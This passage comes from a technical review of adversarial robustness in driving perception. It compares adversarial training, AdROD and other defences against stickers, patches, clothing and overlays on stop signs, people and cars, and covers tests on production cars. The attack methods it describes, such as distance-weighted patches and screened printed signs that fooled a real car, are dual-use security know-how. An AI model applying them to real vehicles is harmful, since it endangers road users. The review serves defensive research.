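The network in the second row looks the most robust, but its median excludes the nearly 90% of clean images that it misclassifies. The remaining images are probably the easiest ones, a problem that Wünsch acknowledges. The thesis reports that transfer kept about two thirds of the original robustness, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was very poor. Transfer from handwritten digits to a dataset that also includes letters worked better. One network kept two thirds of its robustness after retraining on clean images and was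 as accurate as a network trained from scratch.

Retraining on attacked images gave the best balance for CIFAR-100. It took a tenth as long as training from scratch and gave a higher median, although robust overfitting may have weakened the network trained from scratch during its 200 passes through the data.

### A proof for a simple case

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that, for a simplified family of tasks, robustness can carry over to a new task without more adversarial training. Each task resembles the two-class problem of Schmidt and colleagues, where each example is a class average plus random noise. A pre-trained transformer receives clean labelled examples of a new task and classifies an attacked one, without any change to its weights.

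Let $\mu$ be the average of one class, $-\mu$ that of the other, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies. The best weights for clean and attacked inputs are then

$$w_{\text{clean}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ depends on the size of the attack. Suppose one feature has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, and another has an average of 1 and a variance of 1. The clean weights are 10 and 1, so the classifier relies heavily on the faint but steady first feature, which an attacker can cancel with a change of just 0.1. Against an attack with a total size of about 0.35, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the robust weights are about 0.2 and 0.67. The classifier now relies mostly on the strong feature.

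During adversarial pre-training, the transformer learns to make this correction and can then apply it to a new task after seeing only clean examples. With enough layers and pre-training tasks, its robust error approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples grows. A transformer pre-trained on clean data cannot do this, even with unlimited data. Kumano also showed that the robust version can be less accurate on clean inputs and needs more examples. The proof shows that robustness can, in principle, carry over to a new task without new adversarial examples. However, its setting is far removed from camera images, and a vehicle developer would normally fine-tune a detector's weights instead of leaving them fixed.

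### Driving scenes, patches and clothing

None of these studies tested an adversarially pre-trained detector on driving footage. PASCAL VOC and COCO contain cars and people, but the scores average over many other objects, such as sofas and birds. The detectors were particularly weak on small objects, which matters for driving because a distant pedestrian or sign takes up little of a camera image. Under attack on COCO, the three ResNet-50 detectors scored 5.3 to 6.4 on small objects and 22.2 to 26.7 on large ones, using a stricter measure of average precision that also rewards precise boxes. The attacks mostly made the detectors miss objects or report objects where there was only background, and either error could be dangerous on a road.

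Even the best Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC fell from a score of 69.7 to 32.2 under attack. Its clean score was also 10.7 points below the ordinary detector's. The attack used 20 steps, so a longer one might reduce the score further.

Li and colleagues tested only bounded noise in the backbone study. *LipSSD* (2026), which proposes another defence for detectors, warns that adversarial training usually depends on a particular attack, noise limit and loss, and may not carry over to other attacks. The later *PBCAT* study, which shares two authors with the backbone study, tested detectors trained with the backbone recipe against patches and clothing designed to hide people. One clothing pattern repeats across the fabric, and the other resembles camouflage. The tests were digital, with patches added to photographs and clothing shown on computer-generated people. The table shows average precision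 for detecting people under each attack.

| Detector | Training | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Backbone recipe | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Backbone recipe | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
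| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Backbone recipe | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training on noise gave Faster R-CNN substantial protection against all three attacks, but it made FCOS much worse against patches and left DN-DETR defenceless against clothing. The finding that the detection head matters little therefore does not hold for these attacks. The three detectors scored almost the same under bounded noise, but their scores ranged from 23.5 to 56.1 under the patch attack.

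PBCAT also starts from an adversarially trained backbone, but it trains the detector on patches and faint noise together. Faster R-CNN trained on patches alone scored 35.4 under the patch attack, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding faint noise over the whole image during training raised the score to 72.8, most of the way to the full method's score.

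## A detector hardened for stop signs and tested on other objects and attacks

PBCAT puts a separate patch on every labelled object in a training image, whatever its class. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed DOA, tested detectors trained with patches on only one class. Training against patches on stop signs cut attack success on stop signs by about three quarters but did not reduce it on people.

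### Ten attacks on four kinds of object

The group started from YOLO-small, a compact version of YOLO pre-trained on COCO, and hardened a copy against patches on stop signs. They attacked 256 stop signs and 426 people in COCO photographs, and traffic lights in 505 frames and cars in 218 frames of their own footage. They attacked one object per image, adding the patch digitally. An attack counted as a success if the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong label or put the box in the wrong place.

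FTE and SysAdv are newer attacks related to the RP2 stickers. RP2 treats all sign sizes in the camera image as equally likely, while SysAdv uses sizes from recordings of real drives.

| Object | Attack | Success, undefended | Success, hardened for stop signs | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% | −78% |
| Stop sign | FTE | 85.1% | 18.7% | −78% |
| Stop sign | SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% | −74% |
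| Stop sign | SysAdv, smooth texture | 37.5% | 9.3% | −75% |
| Person | Rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | −1% |
| Person | Square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | +10% |
| Traffic light | Flush patch | 44.3% | 23.4% | −47% |
| Traffic light | Wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | −34% |
| Car | Patch in a fixed place | 91.3% | 61.4% | −33% |
| Car | Patch placed freely | 86.8% | 50.4% | −42% |

Average precision on clean COCO images fell from 0.562 to 0.539.

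The rise for square patches on people is about 25 of the 426 people, which could be chance, so it is safest to assume that the training made no difference for people. It helped with cars and traffic lights, but attacks on cars still succeeded more than half the time.

The table has no matching rates for objects without a patch, so some of the remaining failures may be ordinary misses. Even the undefended detector found only about half of the labelled objects in clean COCO images.

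Wu and colleagues computed all these patches on the undefended detector, then tested them on the hardened one. The low rates on stop signs therefore measure resistance to transferred patches, and an attacker who optimised a patch against the hardened detector would probably succeed more often. The failure on people is more certain, since even patches made for a different network worked.

### Object class, patch type and attack strength

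An attack can differ from the training attacks in its target object, patch type or strength. These differences are hard to separate in the ten attacks because the patches changed along with the objects. Patches for traffic lights, for instance, sit beside the light. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that stickers on the important parts of a traffic light are not feasible, and that one patch has to work whether the light is red or green.

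The smooth version of SysAdv changes only the texture, and the hardened detector resisted it about as well as the original. A see-through overlay is a bigger change of type, because it tints the whole sign instead of hiding part of it. With opacity $\eta$, overlay colour $q$ and original colour $x$, each pixel becomes

$$x' = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,q$$

At opacities up to 0.3, the level at which the overlay supplies 30% of every pixel's colour, the hardened detector did worse on stop signs than the group's own defence, also called AdROD. Adversarial training had been slightly better than that defence against all four solid patches, so it carried over to a new texture but less well to a new type of covering. Similarly, noise training had given sign classifiers little protection against stickers. Above 0.3, every detector in the test did badly because of the attack's strength rather than the type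 of patch.

To vary the object class, the group hardened a second detector against patches on people and tested it on stop signs. In the outdoor test, they printed a SysAdv patch, fixed it to a real stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector beyond 12 metres, because the camera could not capture the pattern well enough. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames within 4 metres. The detector hardened for stop signs did about as well as AdROD, against whose two versions the patch's success rate averaged 2.5% and 5.8%. The detector hardened for people did far worse, and was also weaker against overlays than the one hardened for stop signs.

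This looks like a clear effect of object class, but Wu and colleagues give no results for that second detector on people. If its training had simply been weak, it would have failed on stop signs too.

One possible cause is that a detector trained with patches only on stop signs might learn that a colourful square on a flat surface means "stop sign", which would not help it detect people. Li and colleagues warn of a similar problem with location. A training patch in a fixed position relative to the object can reveal where the bounding box should go, so PBCAT places its patches at random within the box. Nobody has tested the stop-sign explanation, but it would be easy to do by putting patches on walls and counting the false stop signs.

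### How well tuned the baseline was

Wu and colleagues propose a defence that competes with adversarial training, so they had less reason to make the hardened detectors as strong as possible. They do not give the training details, including how large the training patches were, how many attack steps produced them, and whether the group generated new patches as the detector learned, as adversarial training requires.

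The comparison also leaves out the most obvious competitor, a detector trained with patches on all the objects it has to find. This need not take much more computation than training on one class, because a single backward pass gives the gradients for every patch in an image. PBCAT, which is not in the comparison, already works this way.

Traffic lights show how much the choice of training object matters. When Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on patches near traffic lights, even the most damaging patch barely lowered its average precision. In the AdROD study, traffic lights were only partly protected, probably because the detector was not trained on such patches, although the two studies used different detectors and measures.

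Other kinds of defence can be just as narrow. SAC, which finds suspicious regions and removes them before detection, cut the success rate of square patches on people from 58.7% to 12.4%. But on stop signs, all four attacks succeeded exactly as often with SAC as without it.

### Detectors generated afresh for each frame

AdROD uses no attacked images in training. Because a patch made for one network often fails on another, it generates new detectors while the car is driving. Khan and colleagues' voting system also combined several networks, but the set was fixed, so an attacker could obtain or copy it and attack all the networks together.

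A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns random numbers into weights for the detector. Generating every weight this way would take a hypernetwork with 635 million weights of its own. AdROD generates only a small correction to each layer's existing weights $\Theta$:

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

If a layer has 256 by 256 weights, $B$ is 256 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 256, so the hypernetwork produces 2,048 numbers for that layer instead of 65,536. This reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million weights.

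The same random numbers determine how AdROD scrambles the image. It divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and rearranges the pixels within each block, using a different order for each colour. Each generated detector learns to work with its own scrambled version, and the scrambling distorts an attacker's pattern. The next table shows what each part contributes against SysAdv on stop signs, with ten generated detectors.

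| Version | Attack success | Average precision, clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Varied weights only | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Scrambled pixels only | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both, keeping every detection | 19.5% | 0.424 |
| Both, with selective merging | 19.5% | 0.541 |

Precision in the fourth row is low because keeping every object that any of the ten detectors reports also keeps their false alarms. The last row shows AdROD-I, the continuous version. It keeps confident detections and adds the doubtful ones on which the ten detectors disagree most, since a patch usually hides an object from some of them but not all. It then merges these with the original detector's results.

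Across the ten attacks in the main test, AdROD-I kept the success rate between 8.8% and 28.8%, a much narrower range than the hardened detector's 9.3% to 67.6%. Wu and colleagues also describe its clean accuracy as better than that of adversarial training, but it scores only slightly higher on the usual measure, at 0.541 against 0.539. On a stricter measure that rewards precise boxes, the scores are 0.358 and 0.346.

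In a vehicle security contest, an outside party filmed two more printed patches from a car travelling at 20 km/h. AdROD-I reduced the success rate of one patch from 75.9% to 31.0% and of the other from 71.9% to 21.9%. These percentages are consistent with tests of only 29 and 32 frames, so they are rough, but the defence was clearly weaker here than on the private road.

The group also tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows everything except the random numbers in use. The attacker generates detectors with the same hypernetwork and optimises one patch against all of them. Using two detectors raised the attack's success rate from 19.5% to 25.7%. With ten, the rate was only 15.3%, and the patch was also much less effective against the undefended detector. An attacker who can generate ten detectors can still use the patch made with two, so the larger attack probably needed more steps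 or better settings, and a stronger attacker may exceed 25.7%.

### Run-time cost and a simulated stop

Adversarial training doesn't increase the time a detector needs to process each frame. AdROD-I takes about 13 times as long as the undefended detector, which reduces the speed on a small vehicle computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. At that rate, a car moving at 40 km/h travels about two metres between frames.

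AdROD-II avoids most of this slowdown by running only the original detector until a tracked object disappears. A tracker predicts where each known object should appear next. If an object vanishes and stays missing for three frames, the system generates detectors one at a time until one finds it again. Without an attack, it runs about as fast as the undefended detector, and under attack it averages 13.9 frames per second. It cannot help with an object that the detector has never found, because the tracker has nothing to follow.

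Wu and colleagues then used a driving simulator to test whether a car would stop for a patched sign. The car began braking once the detector had found the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, the car always stopped before the line at 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed increased. AdROD-I missed no stops up to 40 km/h. AdROD-II missed none up to 35 km/h but occasionally missed one at 40 km/h, because the sign was in view for too few frames to trigger the defence.

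The main simulation processed 20 frames per second, faster than AdROD-I can run on the small computer. When the group reduced the rate to 5–10 frames per second, AdROD-I still missed no stops at 40 km/h, but AdROD-II missed more. The group did not test the adversarially trained detectors in the simulation, so the results do not show whether AdROD would stop a car more reliably than those detectors. The simulation also covers only one manoeuvre.

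### Logos and blank signs

An attacker can start with an object that isn't a road sign. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered company logos and blank round signs until a classifier of German road signs labelled them as signs the researchers had chosen. A car could then mistake an advertisement for a speed limit sign and react to it.

They hardened the classifier by training it on clean and FGSM-attacked images of road signs, weighted equally. The noise limit was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 brightness steps. The table shows how often attacks computed directly on each network produced the chosen label.

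| Starting image | Undefended | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| High-resolution road signs | 54.3% | 2.5% |
| Logos | 85.7% | 11.4% |
| Blank signs with a coloured shape or text | 29.4% | 6.7% |
| Small GTSRB test photographs | 99.1% | 36.4% |

Training on road signs gave the classifier considerable protection against altered logos, although its training data contained no logos. Attacks using altered logos still succeeded more than four times as often as those using high-resolution signs. Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that attacks from outside the training data are a new threat to this defence.

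In the first three rows, the group enlarged the adversarial pattern to fit a big image and then shrank the result for the classifier, which weakens the pattern. The last row, from an appendix, gives results without this resizing and with no limit on which part of the image could change. More than a third of these attacks on ordinary test photographs succeeded, so the classifier had not become very robust even on the kind of image it was trained on.

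The group also tried PGD training. The network failed to learn from the enlarged training set. It did learn from the original set, but it resisted the attacks on high-resolution signs less well than the FGSM-trained version.

Adversarial training cannot prevent their other attack. They printed two signs in narrow strips behind a sheet of tiny lenses, so that the visible sign depends on the viewing angle. In an indoor test, one print showed a speed limit of 60 to a camera at a height of 1.5 metres and "no passing" to a camera at 0.8 metres. The classifier labelled both views correctly. The danger is that a driver and a camera at different heights see different signs.

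### Patches in noisy images

On real roads, images of patches also contain ordinary camera noise. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) combined ten ready-made patches with three kinds of random noise and tested them on general photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 82.7% on clean images to 60.9% with a patch, and to between 12.5% and 19.7% with a patch and noise. YOLOv8, which the patches were not designed to attack, fell from an average precision of 36.7 on clean images to 33.4 with a patch and 15.9 with a patch and noise.

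These results include no test of noise alone, so much of the drop may have nothing to do with the patches. However, a second measurement suggests that patches and noise interact: the attack success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 7.0% with a patch alone to about 28–30% with added noise. These rates seem to count only errors that produced the patch's intended label, since the patch alone caused far more than 7% errors. Random noise alone would not be expected to favour that label.

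Kumar and Agarwal also trained simple classifiers to tell patched images from clean ones, which a car could use as an alarm. The best was about 99% accurate on the patch it had trained on. On nine other patches, the best average was 80% for COCO images and 77% for ImageNet images. With the same method on COCO images, training on one patch gave 86% accuracy on the others, while training on another gave only 73%. Noise that was absent from training lowered accuracy on unfamiliar patches by a further five or six points. Like adversarial training, this defence is less reliable against unfamiliar patterns when it learns from only one.

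### Simulated wear and really damaged signs

Training on artificial damage has produced a more useful kind of transfer. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on about 2,270 photographs of damaged signs and a similar number of undamaged ones. The generator learned to add rust, cracks, dirt and fading to a clean sign, using a list of numbers that describes the damage. The attack varies these numbers and keeps the version that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

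The researchers then retrained a ResNet-18 sign classifier with such damage on half of its training images. Accuracy on signs with real damage rose from 90.1% to 95.4%, more than halving the errors. Training with common distortions such as blur and fog gave 93.4%, two points lower. The researchers do not report in the main text how many damaged signs they tested, and if there were only a few hundred, the two-point difference could be due to chance.

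Wear optimised to confuse the classifier remained a serious problem after retraining. Accuracy under this attack rose from 4.6% to 50.7% on a mixed collection of signs, and from 1.3% to 36.4% on a selection of German signs. Accuracy on clean signs did not fall on either collection. The training therefore helped a good deal with chance damage but much less with optimised wear. Irshad and colleagues did not test whether the training also helps against stickers.

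### Training on several attacks at once

In principle, a developer can include several threat models in the min-max problem. If $S_1$ to $S_K$ are the sets of changes that $K$ different attacks allow, the network can train on whichever attack does most harm to each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{k}\,\max_{\delta\in S_k} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

MTD does this on a small scale when it chooses between an attack on labels and an attack on boxes. Running each attack separately takes $K$ times as much computation to find the changes, and the network must still be trained to resist all the attacks.

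*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) is sometimes taken as a reason to expect little from training on a single attack. The researchers retrained three networks that predict a steering angle from a road image, using images from one of five attacks at a time. The weakest attack, a many-step version of FGSM, became less successful on every network. Its success rate on one network fell from 59.2% to 39.3% after training on that same attack. The other four attacks still succeeded about 90% to 100% of the time, whichever attack had supplied the training images.

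Training on an attack often failed to stop that same attack, so a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing is not the main cause of that failure. Deng and colleagues added ready-made attacked images to the training data, but an attacker could compute new ones against the retrained network. They recommended combining several defences but did not test adversarial training on all five attacks together, which would probably have had the same flaw.

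PBCAT provides better evidence for mixing attacks during training. It uses one gradient to update both the patches and the faint noise, so they do not need separate searches. Although its training included no clothing attacks, it protected Faster R-CNN well against adversarial clothing, which training with patches alone did not do. Even with PBCAT, DN-DETR remained weak against one of the two clothing patterns.

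Training against a stronger attack does not necessarily protect a detector against more kinds of attack. When Li and colleagues doubled the size of the training patches to prepare the detector for clothing that covers most of the body, the detector became less robust to several attacks. They suspect that the larger patches hide too much of the object, or that the network lacks the capacity to learn from them. Faint noise covers the same area but leaves the object recognisable, which may be why it worked better.

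The gap between object classes should be the easiest to close, since a developer knows in advance which objects a car must recognise and can put training patches on all of them. New types of attack are harder to prepare for because the attacker chooses them later. None of these groups trained a road-scene detector on patches, overlays and wear together and then tested it against an attack it had not been trained on.

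## Tests on cars and on the road

Most of the robustness scores so far come from separate images, whereas a car on the road can combine many frames of each sign. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four recent production cars. Across 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack failed every time in 28 and succeeded every time in two. The cars' software is closed, so the group could not tell whether any of the cars used adversarial training. The results show how well published attacks carry over to real cars, but they do not measure how well a defence works.

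### The dispute over distance and angle

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether printed attacks could work on a moving car. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that an adversarial pattern works only over a narrow range of distances, because the number of pixels covering the sign changes as the car moves. A car that takes a majority vote over its frames would then read the sign correctly.

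Researchers attacked YOLO with three kinds of noise, printed the altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to imitate full-size signs a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints and 29% of those with many-step noise. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean prints and 27% of those with many-step noise. The difference was small at 1.5 metres because YOLO already missed 72% of the clean prints, leaving few detections for the attack to prevent.

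Adversarial noise sometimes remained effective at greater distances. One-step noise computed against a sign classifier cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. The group attributed this to the noise's coarser pattern, which a camera can still record from farther away.

They also drove a car towards printed signs fixed to a real stop sign. YOLO mislabelled one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. However, they had not optimised any of the patterns to work at different distances, and they acknowledged that their attack on YOLO wasted effort on irrelevant outputs. They left open whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions.

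Athalye and colleagues printed objects that fooled a classifier from a range of angles, as Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) recount in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. Athalye's group optimised each pattern over many views, as Eykholt and colleagues did with their stop-sign stickers. Changes in distance and angle therefore do not defeat printed attacks in general.

### A production car on a test track

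Morgulis and colleagues then tested printed speed-limit signs on an unnamed production car. They had no access to its sign-recognition software, so they built the attacks against their own classifiers of German signs and relied on the attacks transferring to the car.

The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work, so they screened about 1,500 candidates before printing any. They showed each one on a television, photographed it from various distances and angles, and ran the photographs through a network that had not been used to build the attack. About 100 signs fooled this network in more than 90% of the views in which it recognised the clean version. The researchers chose some of these by hand and printed them at full size.

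On a test track, the group drove past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the car's output. They counted an attack as successful if the car reported the speed limit the attacker had chosen, or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute, which some signs unexpectedly caused. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

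The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening, so a typical adversarial sign would probably succeed less often. But an attacker can do the same screening and needs only one sign that works. The test also covered only one car, from 2019 or earlier.

### A missed frame is not a missed stop

To stop in time at a stop sign, a car must detect the sign before coming within braking distance and keep tracking it from then on. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often attacks prevent this.

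Researchers filmed printed stop signs in nine distance bands, from 45 to 4 metres, and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then drove a simulated car with a tracker, a route planner, and braking and steering controls towards a stop sign, randomly removing detections to match the measured rates. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car cross the stop line, although the detector missed the sign in up to 71.2% of frames.

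The 71.2% average overstates the attack's strength. The detector, YOLOv2, missed every clean sign beyond 20 metres, and the average includes those misses as successes for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

The tracker explains why scattered misses do little harm. It deletes an object only after a set number of misses in a row. If a detector misses each frame with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, six given frames in a row will all be misses with a probability of

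$$0.7^6 \approx 0.12$$

For 40 frames, the probability is below one in a million. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real misses are not independent, and long runs of misses are more likely on a road than in this calculation or in the simulation.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then developed SysAdv by redesigning the attacks for the car's whole approach to a sign. At a steady speed, a car captures as many frames between 40 and 20 metres from the sign as over the last 20 metres, so most frames show a small sign. The attack should therefore weight each size in proportion to $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the sign's width in the image, instead of weighting all sizes equally. The group also limited the attack to distances at which the car can detect the sign and still stop in time. The table shows how often the simulated car crossed the stop line, with ten runs per figure.

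| Attack | Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rise is about 70 percentage points. The 10% figure required an extra change to smooth the pattern. The share of missed frames rose much less, from 41.0% to 62.3% for YOLOv5, but the new misses came at the distances that matter. The same redesign raised the rate of simulated collisions with a pedestrian in an adversarial T-shirt from about 47% to 82%.

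The original attacks' zero success rates also depend on the car's tracker and how hard it brakes. When the group varied both at 35 mph, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 98%. With one tracker setting, the original attack succeeded in 20% of runs when the car braked gently and in none when it braked hard, because a car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from farther away.

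A defence needs the same kind of test, such as the simulated stops that Wu and colleagues used for AdROD. If the car needs 20 metres to stop, better detection at 5 metres does not help, but a modest improvement at 25 metres may be enough for it to stop in time.

### Three attacks on four recent cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both.

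The attacks were RP2, FTE and SIB (a 2019 attack on detectors). The group built each attack against YOLOv5 and again against Faster R-CNN, then put the printed patches on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They drove towards each sign three times at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in afternoon sunshine. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the stop sign before passing it, or the speed limit on passing it. All the cars recognised the clean signs every time.

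The two successful attacks were RP2 built against Faster R-CNN and SIB built against YOLOv5. Both succeeded on the stop sign, with the car that recognised both stop and speed-limit signs. The same car's speed-limit recognition resisted every attack. In total, 6.7% of the combinations succeeded, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models. FTE failed in all ten of its combinations, although its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed production car.

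Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain this. The group had to rebuild all three attacks because the inventors had not released their code. But on the original target networks, the copies of RP2 and FTE performed almost as well as the originals, and the copy of SIB performed better than the original.

The low speed is a more serious limitation. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. The cars in the test therefore had about six times as long to detect each sign, so more of the attacks might succeed at ordinary speeds.

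The group also ran each combination only three times, so an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The group estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. But that estimate includes all five candidate brands, not just the four tested, and assumes that one model represents every car of its brand.

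### How a car's memory changes the odds

The group found that three of the four cars store a sign after detecting it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in every run. The fourth, which recognised only stop signs, had lost it after 20 seconds. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after it stops detecting it.

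With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed throughout the approach, because one correct detection is enough for the car. An attacker who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach consists of $m$ segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in segment $j$ with probability $f_j$. If the segments are independent, the chances over the whole approach are

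$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1-f_j)$$

With five segments and a 50% success rate in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97% of the time. A test on separate frames would give both attacks the same score.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used this model to recalculate the success of printed hiding attacks on stop signs. The white-box columns show results against the network each attack was built for, and the transfer columns show averages over six other detectors.

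| Attack | White-box, frames | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, frames | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

SIB also has an appearing version. Over a whole approach, it succeeded 87.6% of the time in the white-box test and 64.2% after transfer. This was far more often than the hiding version, although its success rate on individual frames was lower.

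These figures are estimates for research detectors, not measurements on cars. The formula also overstates the difference between hiding and appearing attacks, because an attack that succeeds in one segment is usually more likely to succeed in the next.

Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on production cars. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and both successful attacks were on a car that had memory. Differences between the cars' networks must also matter, but outsiders cannot examine those networks.

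Memory makes hiding attacks easier to defend against. If adversarial training cuts an attack's success rate from 80% to 40% in each of five segments, its success rate over the whole approach falls from 33% to 1% under the formula. The same improvement would lower the success rate of appearing attacks only from almost 100% to 92%.

The success of attacks that make a classifier mistake one sign for another, such as a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, depends on how the car updates its memory. If a new label replaces the old one, the frames captured nearest a speed-limit sign decide the result. If the car keeps its first label, the frames captured farthest from the sign decide it. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

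### Realistic patches on real road signs

Outside researchers cannot retrain a production car's network, so the best evidence on adversarial training with realistic patches comes from tests on images. The *REAP* benchmark contains 14,651 real signs in street photographs from around the world. Software tilts and scales a digital patch to fit each sign, and adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast to match the light. The researchers checked the method by photographing 44 signs with and without printed patches.

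The researchers tested Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLOF and the transformer-based detector DINO. For adversarial training, they optimised a new patch for each image with five PGD steps and placed it at random. The table shows attack success rates when the attacker prepares one patch for each of 11 shapes and sizes of sign. The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches, and the large attack uses two patches of 10 by 20 inches.

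| Detector | Training | Small patch, synthetic signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patches, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 73.1% | 39.2% | 82.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial | 43.9% | 5.1% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF | Ordinary | 88.6% | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| YOLOF | Adversarial | 73.4% | 12.7% | 64.3% |
| DINO | Ordinary | 56.9% | 28.0% | 83.5% |
| DINO | Adversarial | 22.6% | 0.1% | 4.3% |

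Adversarial training protected well against small patches on real signs. Only DINO stayed robust against the large patches. The researchers argue that patches this big would attract attention, but earlier sticker attacks used patches of about the same size.

The researchers made synthetic signs by pasting a standard drawing of a sign into a photograph. Tests on these signs exaggerated the danger in every case. Lighting was a major reason. When the researchers stopped adjusting the patch to match the lighting on real signs, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

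In a harder version of the benchmark, with 100 sign types, the adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of those with a small one. The researchers therefore suspected that it had overfitted to patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, which could also cause false alarms. They tested it with patches made for individual signs and patches transferred from other detectors. Neither broke the defence, so they tentatively concluded that the robustness was real and called for more research.

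It is unclear whether adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images. The conclusion of *REAP* mentions a loss of about five points of average precision, but the main results show no loss for any of the three detectors. The five-point figure may come from an earlier version of the benchmark. *REAP* also scores each image separately, so it does not show whether a car would have detected the sign in time.

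### Moving people, unfamiliar detectors and sign borders

Attacks published since late 2025 target some of the conditions that used to protect vehicles. *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) optimised clothing patterns for people who walk, run and pass behind other objects. In video of a person walking in the printed pattern, YOLOv5 detected the person in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% at night. With an older pattern, the figures were 94.1% by day and 80.3% at night, so poor visibility alone does not explain the misses.

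This attack penalises brief recoveries, in which the detector finds the person for a frame or two, so it is better suited to defeating a tracker than an attack that only lowers the average. In digital tests, the pattern made for YOLOv5 also succeeded 64% to 82% of the time on most conventional detectors, but an average of only 29.2% of the time on four detectors that find objects from a text description. None of the targets had adversarial training, and the group did not test how a car would respond.

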